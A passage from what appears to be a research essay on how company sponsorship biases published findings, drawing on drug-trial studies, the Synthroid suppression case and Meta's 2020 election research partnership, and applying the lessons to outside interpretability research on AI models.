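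| Studies in which the method won | Authors' own method | Someone else's method | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-linked authors | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Independent authors | 8 of 10 (80%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The company group does better in the right-hand column only because it contains more inventors, who do better than other people in both groups. Anyone who recorded only affiliations would mistake this difference for a sizeable company effect.

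Chance is a further difficulty. In the right-hand column, the odds of a win are 2.3 times as high for company-linked authors:

odds ratio = (28/12) / (20/20) ≈ 2.3

With only 80 studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.8, so a gap of 20 percentage points could be due to chance. The 2026 survey of sparse autoencoders covered 138 studies, but probably not all compared the method with a baseline. The evidence would be weaker still if some studies shared authors, as DeepMind's negative result and the 113-dataset study do.

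Removing names wouldn't disguise the origin of a paper about Claude's activations, since hardly anyone outside Anthropic can access them. The comparison would therefore work best on open-weight models, which would also give both groups the same access. But this would leave out the closed models, about which companies have the most to hide. Bosten and Kleinberg propose another design, which compares the same researchers' papers before and after they join a company. This removes differences between people, but researchers who join a company also get more computing power and different models.

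### The nearest comparisons in machine learning

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) compared how well papers with and without a company author documented their experiments, not what results they reported. They used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven things that help others repeat an experiment, such as code, open data and hardware details. They compared the two groups separately for each item, conference and year. Papers with a company author did better in 200 comparisons and those without one in 177, with one tie, a difference small enough to be chance.

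Within this overall result, academic papers were better documented than company-linked papers from 2014 to 2017, but company-linked papers have been better documented since 2018. Coakley and colleagues suggest that this may be a selection effect, because companies now send fewer papers to these conferences, and perhaps only ones that contain nothing a competitor could use. If so, good documentation in published company papers would be a poor guide to how open the companies are in general.

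Coakley and colleagues also considered recording each paper's outcome but dropped the idea because one kind of outcome was too rare in their 400 test papers for a language model to learn to classify it reliably.

Medical AI research comes closer to comparing results by funding source. Company involvement is common there too. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* reports that only 38% of 131 studies of commercial eye-imaging systems were independent of the manufacturer. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of software that detects broken bones in X-rays, and separated industry-funded studies from the rest. Sensitivity is the share of real fractures that the software finds, and specificity is the share of cases without a fracture that it correctly clears.

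| Funding | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Other or none | 11 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The industry-funded studies reported higher sensitivity but lower specificity than the others, and the two scores add up to 1.80 with industry funding and 1.79 without it. Husarek and colleagues think selective reporting or favourable study design may have made the funded products look better. The whole pattern could also come from a difference in how readily the products flag doubtful cases, because software that flags more of them will find more fractures and raise more false alarms.

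The groups also differed in what they tested and how. The industry-funded studies covered at most two products, while the others covered four. The two lowest sensitivities, 0.42 and 0.72, came from studies without industry funding that checked the software against CT scans or CT reports. CT can reveal fractures that an ordinary X-ray misses. Husarek and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the industry-funded studies and the others were statistically significant.

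## Drug trials: where the effect of sponsorship has been measured

Husarek and colleagues had only 15 studies of fracture-detection software to compare. Drug research has thousands of trials, and *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an estimate that companies fund about 70% of them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that researchers have published hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s on how this funding affects results. Drug research also has a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that learns of many trials before their results are known.

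### The regulator's files and the journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and state beforehand exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. It must later report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis. The company therefore can't drop a failed trial from the files or quietly change what the trial was meant to measure.

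Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files as a list of what companies had found. They searched the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and asked the manufacturer about any trial they couldn't find.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, in line with the verdict | Published as positive, against the verdict | Not published |
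|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The "questionable" trials include those that missed their main outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

In journal articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) positive. Companies and researchers published 97% of the trials the FDA judged positive and 39% of the others in some form. At those rates, the missing trials alone would have raised the visible share of positives from 51% to 73%. The other half, roughly, of the rise came from 11 trials that appeared in journals as positive although the FDA had not judged them so.

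Turner and colleagues also measured how much better the drugs seemed to work, using a standard effect size:

effect size = (average result on the drug − average result on placebo) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The FDA's data gave 0.31 across all 74 trials and 0.37 for the published trials alone, while the journal articles about the same published trials gave 0.41. The journal figure was therefore 32% higher than the FDA's figure for all trials, and for individual drugs the difference ranged from 11% to 69%. A little over half of the overall inflation came from leaving out unpublished trials, and the rest came from how the articles reported the published ones. The journals exaggerated real benefits, since every drug still beat the placebo when the researchers pooled all its trials.

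Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, though the evidence that Song and colleagues pooled suggests that most publication bias arises before submission. All 74 were company trials, so their study measures selection in company research but does not show that other researchers would have been less selective.

Matters have improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Fifteen trials were positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Of the 15 others, journals reported seven accurately, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 2022 paper counts 4 of 37 older trials here, where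 the 2008 paper has 3 of 36.)

Six of the remaining eight were never published, including five trials of one drug, vilazodone. The other two were published only in a single article that pooled them and reported a positive result. Its authors had changed how they handled data from patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the original method, the effect was 0.10, and chance could easily explain it.

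Effect sizes in the journals were too high by 0.05 for the newer drugs and 0.10 for the older ones, and the gap disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Four drugs are a small sample, especially as one company's decisions about its own trials are unlikely to be independent of one another. The improvement came after leading journals began in 2005 to refuse trials that had not been registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required companies to register trials and report results. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect without them.

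### Company-funded and independent trials

To measure the effect of sponsorship, researchers have to compare company-funded trials with others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that made this comparison, covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Lundh and colleagues wrote it for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

| Finding | Risk ratio, company-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
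|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The figure for harms rests on four papers and is too imprecise to interpret.

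Reviewers of medical evidence check how researchers assigned patients to treatments, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported all their outcomes. Company-funded studies did as well as the others on these checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of the treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore concluded that standard quality checks can't explain the more favorable results of company-funded studies. A trial can pass every check and still compare a new drug with a poor alternative, and reviewers can't tell from one well-run trial whether the company ran others.

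Studies of surgery have not consistently found a link between company sponsorship and positive results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies, of which five found a link and six did not. Most of the 11 had chosen their trials somewhat arbitrarily, so the split may be weak evidence for or against a link in surgery.

These figures could arise without any bias if companies pay for trials of the drugs most likely to succeed. Oostrom accounted for this by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, for instance, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

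Her full comparison used 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%.

sponsorship effect = (47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points

Across all the drugs, the maker's involvement made a drug look 49% more effective relative to the others in its trial. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker paid for the trial, or if an author worked for the maker or had declared a financial tie to it. The effect was slightly smaller when she left out the declared ties. It was 83% when she compared only trials with different company sponsors, and 39% when she compared company trials with unsponsored ones. This difference would be expected if each company's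 trials lean towards its own drug.

The objection was partly right, because companies do test more effective drugs than governments and universities do, so a simple comparison of company and independent trials is misleading. But companies also test their drugs against weaker ones. Oostrom removes both differences by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs, so her 49% figure excludes whatever companies gain by choosing a weak comparison drug.

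### How sponsors get better results

Companies can choose an easy comparison because regulators often approve a drug that has only been shown to work better than a placebo. *Duloxetine compared with fluoxetine and venlafaxine* points out that companies may then have little motive to pay for a trial against an existing treatment. Doctors learn from the placebo trials that the drug works, but not whether it works better than the drug they already prescribe.

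*The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests* cites a survey in which none of 56 company-backed trials of anti-inflammatory painkillers produced results unfavourable to the company. The survey can't show how much of this was due to the choice of drugs and doses and how much to unpublished failures.

A sponsor may also be able to stop a trial when the results look good for its drug. Results fluctuate as patients join, so a trial that ends while the drug happens to be doing well will tend to overstate its benefit. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021) found that in 23 of 42 Danish-approved trials with company involvement, the company could stop the trial for any reason. It cites a review of trials that researchers stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, which overstated the benefit by 29% compared with trials of the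 same treatments that were not stopped early.

Once the results are in, authors can promote a different outcome from the one the company named in advance. This happened in the 11 antidepressant trials that journals presented as positive, none of which had a significant result on the outcome the company had named. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

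Withholding whole trials seems to matter most, at least for psychiatric drugs. When Oostrom added the 77 unpublished trials she had found, the sponsorship effect fell by 20%. Many more were probably missing, because her data contained results for only 23% of a sample of 163 antidepressant trials on a public register. She therefore estimated how much of the sponsorship effect publication bias would explain if roughly four trials had taken place for each one she could see. The estimate was about half under one version of this assumption and about 90% under another. Both figures depend on the hidden trials being similar to the unpublished ones she had found.

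Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large role for trial design, and Oostrom could not observe some things that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients. But the effect shrank after journals began to require trial registration in 2005. This fits her view that publication bias was the main cause, although laws and attitudes were changing at the same time.

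Sponsorship's effect on wording is harder to measure. The best evidence is Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their results less often than those of other studies. Readers who look only at the abstract may not notice the mismatch, and the company often helps write the text. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials* examined 44 company-initiated trials and found no protocol or article stating that the doctors who ran the trial would write or had written the paper.

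### Academic trials that nobody reports

Academic researchers leave many trials unpublished too. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, followed 647 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. A company was formally responsible for 547 of them and an academic investigator for the other 100. By April 2013, exactly 60% of each group had led to a full journal article. (The academic trials all had some company support, if only free drugs, so this isn't a comparison with fully independent research.)

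Equal publication rates suggest that companies aren't the only ones that bury trials, but they don't show that the two groups are equally selective about which results they publish. Suppose a company and a university each run 100 trials, half of them positive, and each publishes 60. If the company publishes 50 positive trials and 10 negative ones, while the university publishes 30 of each, then 83% of the company's published trials are positive, compared with 50% of the university's. Kasenda and colleagues did not compare the results of published and unpublished trials, so their data can't show whether the groups differ in this way.

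### What sponsors' contracts allow

Ethics committees keep the protocols of the trials they approve, and these often set out who controls the data and the paper. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 protocols that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of the trials, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, so it could have prevented publication. Another 18 protocols had other constraints, such as letting the company delay a paper by demanding new analyses or by saying there was no money for them. None of the resulting articles mentioned these powers. Protocols from 2004 had similar terms.

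Kasenda and colleagues found similar results in a larger sample. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 86% gave the company the right to reject or at least review papers. The wording was often too vague for the researchers to distinguish a right to reject from a right to comment. About three-quarters of the articles from trials with such restrictions did not mention them. In 18 cases, the article implied that the authors had been free to publish even though the protocol restricted them.

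Kasenda and colleagues did not examine whether companies had used these rights, but their tables allow a rough comparison. Of the 393 trials with restrictions, 61% led to an article, compared with 72% of the 39 trials whose protocols did not restrict the investigators. With so few unrestricted trials, the gap could easily be due to chance, and most of those trials were academic-led, so they differed in other ways too. The evidence that such clauses affect publication is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they exist.

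Some restrictions on publication are reasonable. Results from one hospital in a large trial can mislead if they appear before the full results, and a company may need a short delay to file a patent. Kasenda and colleagues accept both reasons as long as the delay has a time limit.

The terms had not loosened much a decade later. In the 2021 Danish study, 29 of 32 fully company-sponsored trials restricted what investigators could publish, and none of the patient consent documents mentioned this. The study's researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the protocols, and those agreements prevented them from sharing their detailed data.

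### The Synthroid study

The best-known case of a company using such a clause concerns levothyroxine, a hormone that people take when their thyroid makes too little. The leading brand, Synthroid, dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by its maker's claim that other versions were not equivalent. In 1987 the maker, Flint Laboratories, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to test that claim. Rennie (1997) describes what followed in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*.

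Both sides expected Synthroid to prove better. Dong had published a letter the year before favouring it and one other brand. The company paid $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997), and its staff visited about three times a year to check the work. Each patient took Synthroid and three competing products in random order. By the end of 1990 it was clear that all four products were equivalent.

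Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It sent lists of alleged flaws to Dong and to senior figures at the university, which investigated twice and found only minor problems. *JAMA* accepted the paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days beforehand.

Her contract barred her from publishing the data "without written consent" from the company. University rules forbade such a veto, but nobody there had reviewed the contract when she signed it. She had thought the clause was routine, and a university lawyer had reassured her that such clauses had never prevented publication. After Boots threatened to act, a new lawyer disagreed, and the university told the researchers it would not defend them if the company sued. The first lawyer had relied only on past practice, much as METR had only an informal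 understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would not interfere with its conclusions.

Boots was selling its drug business at the time, and BASF bought it two months later for $1.4 billion. Company employees then published a reanalysis of Dong's data in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They reached the opposite conclusion and did not credit her team. Dong's paper did not come out until April 1997, after the Wall Street Journal had exposed the affair and the FDA had accused the company, now part of Knoll, of misbranding Synthroid.

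Knoll apologised for blocking the paper but never accepted its conclusions. Its president, Carter Eckert, told the Wall Street Journal that he had stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Rennie replied that the company would hardly have tried so hard to block the paper if the results had favoured Synthroid. Rennie was an editor at *JAMA* and worked at the same university, so he was not neutral, but the university's two investigations and the journal's five reviewers support him. He conceded that individual patients' hormone levels had varied between products even though the averages were similar, and that some doctors might therefore hesitate to switch patients.

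Dong's team estimated that switching to cheaper versions could save $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times put the possible cost of the whole delay at more than $2 billion. That figure assumes doctors would have acted on the study, and one specialist told the newspaper he would keep patients on their current medication.

Members of the American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted down a proposal to ask the company to release the paper. The sponsorship could have influenced the vote without any request from Knoll, though members may have had other reasons. At the same meeting, they voted to ask drug companies to remove such clauses from their contracts.

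A seven-year delay is extreme, but in a survey of about 2,100 life scientists published in the same issue of *JAMA*, nearly 20% had delayed publication by more than six months. Of those, 28%, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, said that one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. Rennie notes that the survey doesn't show whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delay.

### What carries over to interpretability

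The closest parallel is between a weak comparator in a drug trial and a weak baseline in interpretability research. A true result can mislead if a company tests its new drug against a poor competitor, or if a researcher tests a sparse autoencoder against a badly tuned probe. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's 2024 study of misuse detection had used a badly tuned probe.

The problem is harder to detect in interpretability. Prozac is the same molecule whoever tests it, so Oostrom could hold the competitor fixed by matching drug names. Two interpretability papers may both use a "linear probe" as a baseline, even though one probe was carefully tuned and the other was a careless attempt. Anyone copying her method would have to rerun the baselines or at least grade their quality.

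Researchers can also change the outcome after seeing the results. In interpretability this seldom breaks a commitment, because researchers seldom name an outcome in advance. Depression trials mostly use one rating scale, which was available for 85% of Oostrom's antidepressant data. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by several competing measures, some of which Chanin found unreliable. A team could pick the measure on which its method did best, and no one could say which one it should have reported.

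Turner and colleagues could detect such changes because companies need the FDA's permission to sell a drug, and the FDA demands the full record in exchange. Nobody needs permission to use an interpretability method, so no regulator can make the same demand. The studies of contracts relied on ethics committees, which hold trial protocols because trials involve patients. An experiment on a model's activations usually has no such committee. A late-stage drug trial also costs $35 million on average and involves hospitals and many staff, so it is much harder to hide than a failed probe.

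The size of the bias doesn't carry over to interpretability either. A drug trial tests one product that its maker wants to work, so a reader can tell whether a result favours the sponsor. In interpretability, a method can succeed by revealing a problem with the company's model. Neither Cochrane's 1.27 nor Oostrom's 49% is therefore a sensible guess for interpretability, and even the direction of the effect could differ between kinds of study.

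Her method might still work for open-weight models, because rival companies can test each other's interpretability methods on them, as Wyeth and Eli Lilly could test each other's drugs. There are far fewer such studies than psychiatric trials, but more can be added cheaply. A university can rerun the whole CHIVE comparison for a few thousand dollars, whereas repeating Dong's study would have taken another group of patients and many months. Her method would not work for closed models, because rivals can't buy access to their internals as they can buy a competitor's pills.

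## Meta's 2020 election studies and research by permission

Only Facebook can change what users see in its news feed and record how they respond, so outsiders need the company's permission to run experiments on the feed, just as they need a developer's permission to study a closed model's activations. In 2020 Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, let a group of academics run such experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election. Both sides made an effort to protect the academics' independence, and an outside observer watched how they did so.

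### How the partners divided the work

Early in 2020, researchers at Facebook approached Social Science One, an organisation that helps academics study data from social media companies. Two of its committee chairs, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, agreed to lead the academic side. They recruited almost all the rest of the 17-person team from Social Science One's advisory committees. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), one of the project's papers, states that Meta had no say in whom the chairs picked. Still, most of the team already knew the company. Nine of the 17 had received research funding from Meta, and 16 had attended an event where it paid for their food, travel or lodging, according to the declarations published with that paper.

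The academics proposed the research questions, which had to concern how Facebook and Instagram affected the election. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). A few academics on each paper had the final say over its analysis plan and text. Meta paid the research costs but gave the academics no money, even for student assistants.

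Meta kept the raw data. Its staff collected the platform records and wrote the code that turned them into tables. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned the participants. Meta's researchers ran most of the initial analyses. The academics reviewed the code, inspected results over shared screens and, where possible, repeated the analyses on de-identified data inside Meta's system.

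The team preregistered 16 analysis plans, filing its hypotheses and methods in advance, and kept each plan sealed until the paper came out. Facebook (2020) promised that this would let people check that the partners "didn't hide any of the results". The company could read each paper before publication and request changes to protect confidential or personal information or meet its legal obligations, but it could not block a finding. For the paper by González-Bailón and colleagues, it asked only for corrections to the descriptions of its ethnicity data and one of its moderation rules. The team had better terms than METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could legally block some of METR's conclusions.

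### The first results

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. One found that conservatives and liberals on Facebook often saw different political news stories. Of the widely posted political news links that fact-checkers had rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals. The other three reported experiments on consenting users, whose feeds Meta altered for three months.

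| Change to the feed | What people saw on Facebook | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Facebook's usual ranking | 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources, and less than half as much political news | No significant change, though people knew less about the news |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | Less like-minded content | No measurable change |

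Stroud and Tucker said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months might have been too short, or the platforms might have been around for so long that changing them made little difference. In a later experiment from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut the amount of content people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and also found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

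Meta soon interpreted the results in its own favour. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization". *Science* and the project's observer both objected to his interpretation. Meta also said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

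### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the observer of Meta's 2020 election studies, spent more than 500 hours in project meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. In a *Science* commentary, he wrote that such independence "is not independent at all", according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*.

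Wagner explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Most concern decisions made before the analysis. The academics could ask Meta to turn off the ranking or get people to leave Facebook for a while. Some also wanted to test whether new features they invented would reduce polarisation, but Meta refused. The academics could therefore study the effects of removing an existing feature, but not whether a better-designed platform would do less harm.

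The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One team had asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, because another group on the project was working with a different kind of it. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He did see Meta's staff offer advice freely about statistical methods.

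Wagner also had doubts about the order of the papers. Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. According to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said that one could read this as an attempt to make the absence of large effects "the big splash". But experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the plan. Because of the order, legislators who were considering rules for social media in 2023 heard the results that suited Meta first, although no finding was removed from the record. The project was still publishing in 2026, when *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reported on its advertising experiment.

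Refusing payment protected the academics from a financial conflict, but Wagner pointed out that many researchers elsewhere couldn't afford to work on those terms. An unpaid project will tend to recruit people from rich universities.

### The dispute over the news feed

Facebook had prepared 63 emergency measures, which it called "break the glass" measures, to slow the spread of harmful content around the election. Clegg told *USA Today* on 22 September 2020 that the company had contingency plans but would not discuss them. The experiment with the chronological feed began two days later and ran until 23 December. Andrew Guess and colleagues did not report the measures in the resulting paper.

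Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that this could have misled readers. The experiment compared a chronological feed with Facebook's ranked feed. If Facebook had temporarily reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, the comparison would exaggerate how well the ranking normally keeps misinformation out. It would also be a poor test of whether the normal ranking polarises people, because participants wouldn't have been using it.

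To see whether the feed had changed, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta that counted views of links to over a thousand news sources. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the months before and after.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the experiment, untrustworthy sources supplied about 2.6% of the ranked feed and 68.8% more of the chronological one, so the ranked feed contained about 41% less of such content. Suppose the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% and left the chronological feed alone:

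ordinary ranked feed = 2.6% / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 3.42%

chronological feed = 2.6% × 1.688 ≈ 4.39%

ordinary difference = 1 − 3.42/4.39 ≈ 22%

The ranking's apparent advantage would be roughly half as large. This estimate probably overstates the critics' case, because the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found covers only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. They also classified news sources by independent ratings, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared false content. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge both differences and add that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the drop.

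Guess and colleagues had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That December, González-Bailón and colleagues on the project team, including the disputed paper's three lead authors, published a study that gives a different account of what Facebook changed. As far as they could tell, Facebook's policies for ranking the feed "did not significantly change during the election period". The emergency measures had instead affected content moderation, including decisions about what may stay up and what people may reshare.

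The difference matters because a post that Facebook deletes disappears from both feeds, while a post that it ranks lower keeps its place in the chronological feed. The critics are right if the measures changed the ranking, but if the measures mostly removed posts or stopped them from spreading, both groups in the experiment saw less misinformation than usual and the comparison between them may be roughly fair. The evidence is mixed. The team's timeline includes a September 2020 decision to stop ranking posts higher for drawing angry reactions.

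The experiment ran during a highly unusual period. González-Bailón and colleagues followed about a billion posts and found that the number of widely reshared posts rated false fell by about 90% between July and the start of December, then rose about tenfold as Facebook withdrew its interventions. By their dating, the first period of intense intervention covered 63 of the experiment's 91 days.

Meta could settle much of the argument by saying which measures it used and when. The academics on the project asked for these details, but Meta refused, saying that publishing them could help adversaries and make the measures less effective. That reason is plausible, but the refusal left its own research partners to piece together the timeline from a leaked congressional memo, news reports and a journalist's book.

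*Science* published the critics' letter with an editorial because its editors wanted to qualify the original paper's conclusions more prominently, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. There is no sign that Meta introduced the measures to influence the study, and the election is enough to explain them. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company that knows it is being studied could deliberately influence the results in this way. The researchers had preregistered their plan for the experiment, but Meta had no obligation to keep the feed as it was or to tell anyone when it changed.

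### Ties that readers don't see

The election project published its authors' ties to Meta in detail, which seems unusual. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counted a paper as tied to industry if any author had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. This test is broader than counting company co-authors, the method used in studies of language-processing research.

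By this test, 49% of the papers had a tie, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the study's authors thought should have been declared.

About a third of the academic editors had similar ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published. The study estimates that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones.

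These figures may well be too low, because the study relied on public records. When it checked editors' CVs, it found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. But the definition of a tie also includes some fairly remote connections. For example, a biologist who once wrote a paper with a Google employee counts as tied when she publishes a study of Twitter.

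The study found that authors' ties to the companies were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common than expected in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users' behaviour, or may have funded people who already studied it. The study did not test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies. Other researchers can't easily check the coding, because the study's authors withheld their data and code to avoid identifying individuals. They also declare a few connections of their own, including conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta.

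### When openness is selective

The same four authors had already argued that the usual signs of open science can make company-linked research look more independent than it is. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call some partnerships "performative collaboration", in which the company mainly aims to promote its message or improve its image.

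Preregistration is less reassuring when one partner already has the data. A company can try several designs in private and then preregister the one that gives the answer it likes. Registered reports have the same problem, because a journal accepts them on their question and method before the results are known, and it can't tell whether the company has already looked at the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't show that Meta did this in 2020, and Meta had little opportunity to do it in an experiment on an election that hadn't happened yet. The risk is greater for studies of records that a company has held for years.

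A company can also share some data but withhold the most important part. In a project on teenagers' well-being with the nonprofit Center for Open Science, Meta agreed to give data to four research groups but barred them from requesting the content that the teenagers had seen. Meta's own researchers had studied such content and found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The four groups had no way to find this difference, even if they could publish all their results.

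Independent researchers often can't meet the same standards of openness. They reanalyse old datasets, and some advocates of preregistration consider it unsuitable for such work. The platforms' terms may also forbid researchers to share the data. A journal that rewards preregistration, open data and huge samples will therefore tend to favour papers written with a company's help, whatever they conclude.

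Some of the paper's criticisms are less convincing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain that the election project used a stricter test for harms than Meta's own research used for benefits. In one of the project's experiments, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, so the researchers did not count the result as significant. An internal Meta study of well-being had accepted any p-value below 0.1. But correcting for many tests is good practice, so the complaint is better directed at Meta's lenient internal study than at the academics.

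They also compare the emergency measures to fitting air filters in factories only while someone measures the pollution. The analogy captures the effect on the experiment but wrongly suggests that the experiment was the reason for the measures.

### How far this applies to a model's internals

The safeguards in the election project covered the analysis and the writing, and by Wagner's account they worked. They did not affect which experiments Meta would permit or how it changed the feed while the experiments were running. An AI company could give outside researchers the same protections and still decide which experiments to permit and change its systems during them.

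Academic research on a closed AI model would have almost the same problem with the choice of questions as Meta's election studies. The company would decide which versions, layers and training checkpoints the academics could use. If it allowed them to read activations but not change them, they couldn't show that a component causes a behaviour, even if they were free to publish whatever they liked.

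Outside researchers would also depend on company staff to tell them where in a model to look. In the auditing game, Anthropic's researchers knew from an earlier study which layer to train their natural language autoencoder on. An outsider unaware of that study might have picked a later layer and reported in good faith that the method failed.

Researchers can guard against undisclosed changes more easily when they study a model than when they study a social network. They can't rerun the 2020 election without Meta's emergency measures, but a company can keep an exact copy of a model, and researchers can repeat their first experiments at the end of a project to check whether the activations still match. Matching activations wouldn't show that the copy is the model customers use, which the company can change or surround with hidden instructions without notice. A study could then be accurate about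 a version that hardly anyone uses, much as the feed experiment may have described conditions that existed on Facebook for only a few months.

AI companies would have less excuse than Meta for withholding raw data. Meta's main reason was its users' privacy, but activations that a model computes from a researcher's own prompts contain nothing about the AI company's users. A company could still cite trade secrets, or say that details of its safeguards would help people get around them. Meta gave its partners a reason similar to the second for not describing the emergency measures, and they had no way to test it.

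## Remedies: registration, contract terms and deeper access

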